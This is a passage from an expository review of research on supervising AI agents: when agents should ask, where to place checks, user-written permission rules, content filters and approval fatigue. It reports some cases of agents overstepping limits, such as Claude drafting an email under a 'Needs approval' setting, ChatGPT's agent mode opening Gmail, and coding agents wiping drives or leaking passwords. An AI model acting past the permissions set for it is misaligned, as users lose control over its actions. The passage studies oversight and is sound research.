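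Someone also has to decide what L is. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a policy attached to particular tools should determine which actions count as high impact, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. This guards against the model failing to ask because it has misjudged the stakes. It works less well when one tool does many things, as Marketplace messages did for Robb. The designer would then have to split the tool, for example by giving the agent a separate one for sharing an address.

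Some limits shouldn't depend on the calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach with separate penalties for interruptions, questions, execution errors and privacy, and adds a term for severe losses. It also rules out any external action for which the agent's authorisation is unknown, though the agent may still ask for permission. Without such a limit, an agent could add up enough small conveniences to justify doing something its user never allowed.

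### Missing information and limited attention

An agent may also need to ask because it doesn't know something. *Designing for Doubt* gives the example of a manager who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. A request to approve $500 for Sarah Jones would hide that the agent had guessed both. Asking which Sarah is safer, because the manager can't answer by clicking "yes". On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who answers such questions is a consultant, and one who approves requests is an approver. In practice, agents often need a consultant. Anthropic found that 35% of Claude Code's stops during its work were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request, while only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A model sorted the stops, so the percentages are approximate.

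Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 17%, and after two to 10%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point another search isn't worth doing, and the agent should ask.

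Wang and colleagues also split the simple rule's c into the burden of notifying the person, the burden of answering, and a penalty for each period the task stays unfinished. This changes when the agent should ask. If it has other work to do, it can benefit from asking early, since it can keep working while the question waits. If it finds the answer in the meantime, it withdraws the question, and the person has only had to deal with the notification.

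With several agents, a question worth asking on its own may delay a more urgent one. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. They propose estimating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method's average penalty was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The simulations assume that the person's answers are always correct and that the system has accurate estimates of how likely a search is to succeed, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. For someone with an inbox agent and a travel agent, the results suggest using one queue for both agents' questions, with the urgent ones first.

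### Checks during a long task

The rule for a single question is also of little help with a task that has many dependent steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checks in such a task. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and editing an image. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said it would be easier to do the work without the agent than to check every step.

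The participants usually followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from that step on.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time to finish a task correctly. If every step has the same reliability and timings, it looks like this:

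T(i, j) = C + P₀ × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D × (m − i) + K + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

Here, i is the last step the user has confirmed and j is the step where she checks next. C is the time to confirm the result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, K the time to explain a correction, and R the time for the agent to redo one step. P₀ is the probability that every step since the last check is right, and Pₘ is the probability that the first error is at step m. The sum covers every step where the first error could be. V is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task, which depends on where the later checks go. An algorithm starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best place for each earlier check.

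If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step image-editing task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps. At 10 seconds a step, that takes 110 seconds. If she also checks after step 4, it has to redo only 3 steps, which takes 30 seconds. The earlier check takes her 10 seconds whether or not there is a mistake.

### Testing the schedule with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule against a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played Overcooked, a cooking game. Participants did each task under both methods, with different content but an error at the same point, and also did one run without an error.

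Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming, but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. Time fell by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for late ones. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

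The study's conditions favoured intermediate checks. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, compared with about two-thirds of runs expected from the reliability figures that Zhou and colleagues used to plan the checks. Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, and execution took up 78% of the total time. Someone who lets an agent run in the background loses less time when it has to redo work, which favours fewer checks.

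The exact placement of checks may matter less than their number. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their calculated schedule with checks at random steps. Too few random checks led to much repeated work, and too many wasted time on confirmation. With about the right number, random placement was only slightly slower than the calculated schedule. A designer without good estimates for every step can therefore still get most of the benefit by using about the right number of checks.

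The formula assumes that the user always recognises a wrong result, which sets d to 1, but participants missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 runs in the first study. The formula also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. An agent can redo a shopping cart before checkout, but not an email it has already sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the Thursday meeting example, the schedule could determine when the agent shows the draft reply, but the agent should always stop before attaching the budget.

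### What more reliable agents change

Zhou and colleagues based their error rates on agents available in 2025. They set the chance of getting a step right at 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked. These tasks take 8, 12 and 16 steps respectively, so an agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing any one of them without a mistake, in line with the benchmarks of the time.

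Agents have improved a great deal since then. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a computer desktop, a general-purpose model reached 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. If a 16-step task succeeded that often, each step would be right about 99.1% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' calculation for a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step when reliability is 70% or lower. The number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains.

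A rough approximation shows how this works for longer tasks. If errors are rare, a stretch of n steps has a chance of about n × (1 − r) of containing one, where r is the reliability of each step. When there is an error, the user inspects about half of the stretch, and the agent redoes about half. The time per step is then lowest when

n ≈ √(2C / ((1 − r) × (D + R)))

With the image-editing timings, the best interval between checks is about 4 steps at 91% reliability, 12 at 99%, and 39 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the best interval only about three times as long, because each remaining error wastes more time when checks are further apart.

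People also give better agents longer and harder jobs. The best score on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026 was 41.7% when every checkpoint had to pass, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*. A final result can also look better than the work behind it. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which tests the final state, but 75.7% on a version that judges the subgoals along the way. Users can skip intermediate checks on a short, familiar errand that the agent nearly always gets right, but they still need some during a job that runs for hours, and always need one before anything irreversible.

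### Asking only about sensitive messages

There are reasons to ask selectively besides saving time. In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how asking selectively affects people's privacy concerns and trust. In their study, 450 people in the United States used an agent that chatted in their place, either with two colleagues at a weekly meeting or with two relatives planning a trip. Software played the colleagues and relatives, but the personal information was real. Each participant had supplied three facts that were fine to share and three they didn't want the others to know.

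The experiment tested three kinds of personalisation at three levels of autonomy, with 50 people in each of the nine groups. The agent had all six facts, only the three harmless ones, or none. At the lowest level of autonomy, the participant approved or edited every message. At the highest, the agent sent everything and the participant could only watch. At the intermediate level, a second model looked for sensitive information, and the agent asked for approval only when that model flagged a message.

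Careless personalisation harmed participants' attitudes towards the agent about as much when they approved every message as when they could only watch. Among those who approved every message, people whose agent had all six facts reported more privacy concern than people whose agent had only the harmless ones, by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 1.10 points less willing to use the agent and trusted it 0.88 points less. When the agent asked only about flagged messages, the gap in willingness fell to 0.05 points and the gap in trust to 0.16. The gap in concern narrowed to 0.66, but that change was not statistically significant.

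Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived control. People whose agent asked selectively felt more in control than those who approved every message, even though they had less control in practice. People who felt more in control also reported less concern and more trust. An agent that asks only when a message contains something private shows the user that it is checking for what she cares about, whereas one that asks about twenty harmless messages leaves the checking to her. However, the researchers measured control and trust in the same survey after the chat, so which one caused the other is less certain than the difference between the groups.

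The gap narrowed partly because people rated the agents without sensitive facts worse when they asked selectively. For the agent with all six facts, asking selectively lowered concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 compared with asking every time. But it lowered willingness by about 0.37 points for the agent with only harmless facts, and raised concern by about a point for the agent with no personal facts. Perhaps telling people that an agent will look out for sensitive information makes them think about a risk they would otherwise have ignored. Selective questions are therefore most useful when the agent has access to things it shouldn't repeat. In this study, where the task didn't require those facts, withholding them from the agent worked at least as well.

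The expected-cost rule gives another reason to ask selectively. Suppose 2 messages in 100 would each cause a 30-minute problem, and the detector flags 5, including both bad ones. At 10 seconds per question, asking about all 100 takes the user nearly 17 minutes. Asking about only the 5 takes 50 seconds and gives her the same chance to stop both. The probability of a problem, p, is 40% among the flagged messages, compared with 2% among all 100. She may also read each question more carefully when there are fewer of them.

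Selective questions depend on the detector finding sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues excluded and replaced 11 participants because the system had missed sensitive information and never given them a correct warning, and another 3 because it had warned them when their messages contained nothing sensitive. That makes sense for an experiment on how people respond to selective questions, but it means the results reflect a detector that works at least once for everyone who needs it. A real user whose detector misses something gets no question and may assume that nothing private was sent.

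Even a correct warning helps only if the user recognises the problem. Among participants whose agent had all six facts, 37% overlooked leaks of information they had just marked as private. If a detector caught half of the leaks and a user noticed 63% of those it flagged, together they would stop fewer than a third of all leaks.

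## Setting rules and filters in advance

A user can also make some decisions before the agent starts. If she forbids a kind of action, the agent doesn't need to ask her about it, and she can't approve it by mistake when she is tired. Robb's "Allow Always" was a standing rule for a whole channel, but a rule can instead cover what an action does.

### How a standing rule works

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system of this kind and tested its rules on people. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. Software then applies the rules as follows.

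1. When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads the name, description and expected inputs of each tool, and labels what the tool can do. One tool can have several labels.
2. The software stores the labels for later use.
3. When the agent requests a tool, a program standing between the agent and the service looks up the rules for that tool's labels.
4. If several rules match, the strictest wins. "Never" beats "ask", and "ask" beats "allow".
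5. If no rule matches, or the model was unsure of a label, the program asks the user.

Suppose a user allows sending but wants the agent to ask before it reads private data. A tool that emails the user's bank statements both reads private data and sends it, so the agent has to ask. The program enforces this regardless of what the agent's model outputs.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed an earlier form of the idea in 2007, for people supervising automated vehicles. Their "delegation interfaces" let an operator give the automation a goal, a detailed plan or a set of limits, the way a coach calls a play and leaves the team to carry it out. Those operators knew the machinery well, and Yan wanted to know whether people with no technical background could also set useful limits.

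Labelling tools by consequence only partly solves Robb's problem. The model labels a tool once, from its description, and doesn't check what the agent enters each time it uses the tool. A tool for Marketplace replies would get the label "send" whatever the reply revealed, so a designer would still have to split the tool or check the content of each message.

The labels can also be wrong. On 100 tools that Yan held out for testing, the model's full set of labels matched the human annotators' for 69%, and its main label matched for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones should be easier. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11% and raised the unnecessary interruptions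 to 7%. Most of the mistakes were made with high confidence, and only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

These figures are for honest tool descriptions. Yan didn't test misleading ones, which a malicious developer could easily write, and considers the labelling too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself. A designer can avoid part of the problem by labelling by hand the few tools that can spend a user's money or delete her files.

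### Three ways of giving permission

Yan assigned the labels by hand for the main experiment, so labelling errors couldn't affect its results. The study ran in August 2026, and Yan registered the planned analysis before collecting data. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, covering morning email and calendar, a trip to the airport and evening planning.

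The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's task, whether or not they were useful. The overreaching actions were to phone the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

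One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. In a second group, of 44, an automated reviewer let 8 routine actions through and referred the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included every action that overreached, so this reviewer made no dangerous mistakes. The remaining 35 people first set a standing rule for each of the four consequences. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside their rules and ran automatically.

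| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests that users approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Requests to post publicly that users approved | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |

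The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the other two groups didn't block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

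Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four consequences. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The rules didn't clearly save time either. People who wrote them answered about seven fewer requests than people who approved everything, but spent roughly half a minute setting them. The net saving was about 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since the user sets the rules only once.

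All three groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably. A designer who relied on those ratings would have missed that one group let through far more overreach. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with selective questions showed a similar gap between how much control people felt they had and how much they actually had.

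The experiment may overstate how badly people did. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant was happy to have it. Someone who sees an offer of $12 insurance and says yes has arguably authorised it, and more than 80% of people in every group approved the call to the airport. Participants couldn't lose real money or privacy, which may also have made them more willing to approve actions. But these doubts apply to all three groups, so they don't explain why one group approved so much more.

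### Did writing rules make people less careful?

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is about to act. Yan emphasises this gap between having a preference and committing to a rule, and it explains why the rules helped so little.

Postponing decisions with "ask" doesn't explain why the rule writers did worse than people with no rules. If "ask" had only postponed their decisions, they should have refused requests about as often as people without rules, who reviewed each action. At that group's approval rate of 40.3%, they would have approved about 80 of their 199 requests instead of 133. Even counting the 15 actions that ran automatically, they would have blocked 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the group without rules.

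"Never" rules may also have raised the approval rate by removing the requests people were most likely to refuse. Counting every overreach action, including those that never reached the user, avoids this problem. By that measure, 60% of the overreach went ahead among the rule writers, compared with 40% among those asked to approve every action. Even if the rule writers would have refused all 15 of the actions that ran automatically, their figure would be 54%.

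The groups may have differed. Yan's random assignment produced too few rule writers, so Yan extended recruitment and put all the later participants in that group, where they make up 19 of the 35 members. Without them the gap is larger, at 25.0 points compared with people who approved everything and 19.0 compared with those who had the automated reviewer, so the late recruits didn't create the result. But that leaves only 16 randomly assigned rule writers, against 34 and 44 people in the other groups. Random assignment with equal odds would rarely produce such uneven numbers. Perhaps more people gave up when they reached the rules, and those who stayed were more agreeable. This is hard to rule out because Yan analysed only completed sessions.

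Differences in what people wanted seem to matter less. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, after asking, or never. Accounting for those answers only narrowed the gap in approval rates between the rule writers and the group with the reviewer from 20.6 points to 19.5. Rule writers also approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

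The number of requests isn't the explanation either, since people with the automated reviewer answered almost as many as the rule writers did. The rule writers spent less time on each one, about 9 seconds compared with 12. This is only a hint that they were paying less attention, because some of their requests were easier, such as whether to message a roommate about the trip.

Lower vigilance is therefore a plausible explanation for the extra approvals, though the study doesn't establish it. The two groups may have understood a request differently. Yan had told people with the reviewer that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which made each request a mild warning. People who had chosen "ask" may have taken the same request as a sign that everything was working as planned. A further experiment could have people write rules but have the assistant ask about every action regardless.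 If they still approved more than people who had written no rules, writing the rules would be the cause.

Until someone does that experiment, a designer shouldn't treat "ask" as the safe middle option. When a user already knows her answer, a firm rule protects her better. In Yan's simulated day, "never" for private data would have blocked two kinds of overreach without blocking any required action, though people couldn't have known that in advance. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask", and when the requests came, 15 of those 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their messages.

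For the other three consequences, "never" rules did block required actions. Participants set only six such rules, which blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. A person who forbids all sending stops the embarrassing public post, but she also stops the reply to her dinner host. Sending is too broad a category for one answer. The rule "Never post publicly, but message anyone I name" would have blocked the post and allowed the reply.

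Few people will write rules that specific without help. Yan suggests that software could propose them, for example by offering to allow messages to a recipient after the user has approved several. Before the user chooses "ask", it could also show some of the actions she would be asked to approve.

### Rules learned from past choices

Software could go further and work out the rules itself. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), tried this for one kind of decision, whether an agent may share a piece of personal data with a tool. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training an assistant. Each question described a task, the tool and the data, and offered four answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

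On average, participants in Wu and colleagues' study chose "always" for 33.8% of the requests and "never" for 10.7%. They settled 44.5% of requests in advance this way, while Yan's participants settled 18.6% of their rules in advance. The studies differ in other ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that Wu and colleagues asked about particular cases. It is easier to say whether a music service may always see your listening history than whether an agent may always read private data. "Always" was most common for entertainment (55.6%) and least common for finance (22.2%).

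Wu and colleagues then built a system that used a language model to predict the answers from the person's earlier decisions and background, such as age and attitude to privacy. It also used the decisions of people who had answered similarly, as a film service does when it recommends titles. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, leaving the user to decide the rest.

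Wu and colleagues' 85.1% comes only from cases where the person answered "always" or "never". Of those answers, 69% were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. With no history of the person's decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program. Adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%. The test left out every case in which the person wanted the assistant to ask again, and a real assistant would have to recognise those cases too.

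Wrongly sharing data is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the user can't take the data back. The full model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never". Its accuracy exceeded 90% for about a third of users, but averaged 69.7% for the fifth it predicted least accurately. For one person, who shared freely for travel and health but not for finance or shopping, it was right 49% of the time. People who make careful distinctions are hard to predict, and they would probably mind a mistake most.

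A model trained on people's past choices also learns their mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' study, when participants wrongly believed the task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model trained on their decisions would learn to share it too. Similarly, a model trained on the choices of Yan's rule writers might wrongly predict that they wanted an assistant to read their messages. It would be safer to have the user confirm any rule the model suggests, and to exclude data such as passport numbers from automatic sharing.

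### What proposals and products offer

Researchers have proposed many other ways for users to control agents. Michael and Roesner compared 21 of these proposals with five commercial products in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), and found that the proposals have three main aims. Twelve try to spare the user effort, for instance by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven express the rules in a precise form based on established security principles. Twelve enforce the rules by a fixed procedure, so that an AI model's judgement can't change the outcome.

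None of the 21 achieves all three aims, although several achieve two. The aims conflict. "Don't share my address with strangers" takes a few seconds to write, but software can't enforce it without definitions of "share" and "strangers". A language model can supply them but may misunderstand the user, while a user who writes them herself needs to learn something close to a programming language.

Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after set-up, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

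Commercial products handled changes to permissions better, but mostly made users choose between constant requests for approval and an automated reviewer they could barely influence. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried Anthropic's Claude and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat and agent modes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that required permission, and users couldn't approve a kind of action in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controlled a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail freely.

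A setting could also fail to work as labeled. Claude offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool, but with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval.

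An unsent draft does no harm, and many users would be glad not to approve one. But someone who chose "Needs approval" could not know that a model was making exceptions, and could stop it only by blocking the tool. Codex was clearer because its automated reviewer was off until the user switched it on, although it then covered every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had given it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had the permission when they reopened it. Companies change these products often, so this may be out of date. A user can check in a few minutes by setting a permission, asking for a harmless action that uses it, then trying to withdraw the permission and asking again.

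### Filters on what a person sees

People also set rules for what reaches them. An agent that sorts a feed or manages the comments under a video has to decide what its user sees. Social media companies have offered controls for this for years. These controls have the same problems as permission rules, and researchers have studied them for longer.

Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 social media users while they tried several kinds of filter on a simulated feed, including a list of words to block, and a switch and sliders for "toxicity". They also looked at Intel's Bleep, a tool for voice chat in games with a separate slider for each category of abuse, such as misogyny or name-calling.

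People understood the word list at once, because a post containing a listed word disappears. But the list blocks a word regardless of who uses it or why. An Australian pointed out that a word many people find obscene is often friendly where he lives. Others worried about blocking posts by groups that have reclaimed a slur and use it among themselves. Word lists are also easy to evade by changing a word's spelling. One woman disliked having to type slurs to block them.

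Sliders and categories required less typing, but people couldn't tell what they did. Nobody had defined "toxicity" for them, and some saw no difference between neighbouring levels. One interviewee asked what would happen if she allowed name-calling but blocked misogyny, and a post contained both. Yan's software always applies the strictest rule in such cases, but a user can rely on this only if that rule appears on the settings page. Examples of what each level would remove helped people understand the sliders, but also showed them some of what they wanted to avoid.

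Many interviewees were reluctant to filter much because they feared missing something. A comedian who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing them, since they might warn her of real danger. A filter that moved threats to a separate folder would be useful to her, but deleting them could be dangerous.

Configuring the tools also took effort. One man said he used his phone when he was tired after work and wouldn't click through that many settings. A woman who used social media to relax on her lunch break objected that it was "supposed to be fun". Jhaver and colleagues had chosen people likely to benefit from these tools, so a typical user would probably put in even less effort.

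### Filters in the user's own words

Language models also let users filter content by describing what they don't want to see. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared this method with two older ones, writing keyword rules and labelling example comments. The 37 participants, who had no programming experience, imagined that their video about gun control had gone viral. They had 15 minutes with each method to build a filter for the video's comments.

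On average, descriptions caught 23 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than keyword rules did, and about 21 points more than filters trained on labelled examples. Most of the benefit came within five minutes. But descriptions were no better than keyword rules at leaving alone the comments people wanted to keep, and they hardly improved with more time. Participants found it easier to add another kind of unwanted comment than to define an existing kind more precisely.

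Filters based on language models can also remove too much, including posts that are only loosely connected to the filtered topic. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) identifies this weakness in existing systems and proposes using one model to interpret the user's wishes and another to judge each post.

Some people in the 2024 comparison found it hard to describe what they wanted and preferred to label examples. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) combines written descriptions with labeling in Puffin, a tool for people who publish videos on YouTube. The user gives a short description or an example comment, and a model expands it. Puffin then picks 20 comments on which the model gives inconsistent answers, and the user labels them. Puffin uses these labels to add written criteria for what to catch and what to leave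 alone. When the filter later makes a mistake, the user can explain what was wrong, choose among suggested changes, and see how many mistakes on past comments each change would fix or create.

Ten YouTube creators used Puffin for three weeks and wrote 41 filters. Twenty-three were for unwanted comments, including spam, sarcasm and speculation about the creator's love life. The other 18 found comments the creator wanted, such as questions to answer or ideas for new videos. One man thought he knew what he was looking for until he had to label the examples and realised that his preferences weren't clearly formed.

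Like word lists, these filters lacked context. When two viewers insulted each other in a thread, one creator's filter treated it as a personal attack on her. Filters for irrelevant comments worked badly because the model had no information about the video. A designer can fix some of this by giving the model the video's description and the rest of the thread, but each addition makes the filter cost more to run. Puffin already cost $20 to $30 per person per week. It used a model from 2023, and newer small models would presumably be cheaper.

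How much control the creators wanted depended on what the filter would do. They preferred whatever was easiest for a filter that only collected interesting comments, but wanted precision for one that removed comments from a public channel, since a mistake would silence a viewer. Puffin therefore lets the user choose separately what happens to the comments a filter catches, with options that include leaving them alone, holding them for review, and deleting them. A cautious user can leave the comments alone at first and read what the filter catches for a week before letting it hide anything.

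Giving users more influence over a filter doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In a separate test, 16 people compared the guided method with one that improved the filter automatically. All of them preferred the guided method, and they thought it performed better, but Wang, Yurechko and Zhang measured no significant improvement. Yan's participants were similarly satisfied with rules that protected them less. The misjudgement is especially hard to notice with a filter, because the user never sees the comments it wrongly hides.

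A filter can also change a post instead of hiding it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed a man recovering from binge-eating disorder who wanted to see his friends' pictures but not the food in them. Their browser extension lets a user describe such a trigger, then blurs, repaints or rewrites the part of a post that matches. In two user studies, people felt safer and more in control, and could visit communities they had been avoiding. The extension marks every post it has altered, which matters most when the user wants to reply, because she might otherwise answer words the other person never wrote.

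Social media companies have begun to accept requests in plain language too. In February, Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced Dear Algo, which lets users of the social network Threads ask to see more or less of a topic. The first version worked only through public posts, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. A public post may suit a request for more basketball, but a woman grieving after a miscarriage might not want to announce that she needs to see fewer posts about babies. WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* reports that Threads added a private version in June.

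Interpreting a request is risky if the user can't see the result. In *PILOT* (2025), a design for building feeds, the model only suggests filters. It proposes up to eight from a plain-language request, each takes effect only if the user accepts it, and the model has no part in ranking the posts. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes an editable log of the user's instructions, with controls to strengthen or weaken the effect of each one. Someone who asked for less politics before an election could find that instruction months later and remove it.

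Dear Algo requests avoid that chore by expiring after three days, and permissions for agents could expire too. Robb needed Muse to answer questions about one keyboard, so "allow replies about this listing until it sells" would have been enough. That permission would have ended when the keyboard sold, so he wouldn't have had to remember to revoke it before listing the next item.

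## Writing approval requests that people read

An "ask" rule like those Yan's participants wrote protects a user only if she reads the requests, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them.

### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so users can usually save time by clicking "allow" without reading. This habit does no damage until a harmful request arrives that looks like the others. Adding requests can therefore make a user less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study without human participants, treats attention as limited. A user reads every request when there are only five, but lets a malicious action through when she is on her three-hundredth.

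In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it executes most commands or changes files. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions, but 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger in it. Still, judging by the figure for plans, users do reject some requests. A plan usually arrives before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, while a request for a single action interrupts the work and may be just a line of code.

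Many users avoid the requests altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from a terminal had written a rule allowing some kind of command in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Someone who allows all Python commands because she is tired of approving routine tests has also allowed a Python program that deletes her files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

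People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster, and another approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

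### A planted command in front of 1,053 people

Approval rates can't show how often people miss a dangerous request, because nobody knows how many of the approved requests were dangerous. Anthropic measured this with the planted-command test mentioned earlier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

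The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). The share of commands testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

The drop from 17% to 5% seems to reflect approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their own work, or not recognised what the command would do. The study's main limit is that testers may not have cared much about files that weren't theirs. A developer protecting a year of her own work would probably check more carefully.

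Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, not from tracking anyone's attention over time. The commands were also blatant, which favors a reviewer designed to block destructive actions, and Anthropic makes the reviewer that performed better. These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

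Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed.

### Damage that users let through

Real cases show that approval can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Agents had overwritten work, wiped drives and leaked passwords. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss.

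A failure in the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, and a few reports involved both failures. These counts can't show how common such damage is, because people mostly post about disasters and 83 of the reports described a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. They do suggest that more of the trouble comes from users no longer receiving requests than from users misunderstanding them. Clearer wording can't help users who have already turned requests off, but it may give others less reason to turn them off.

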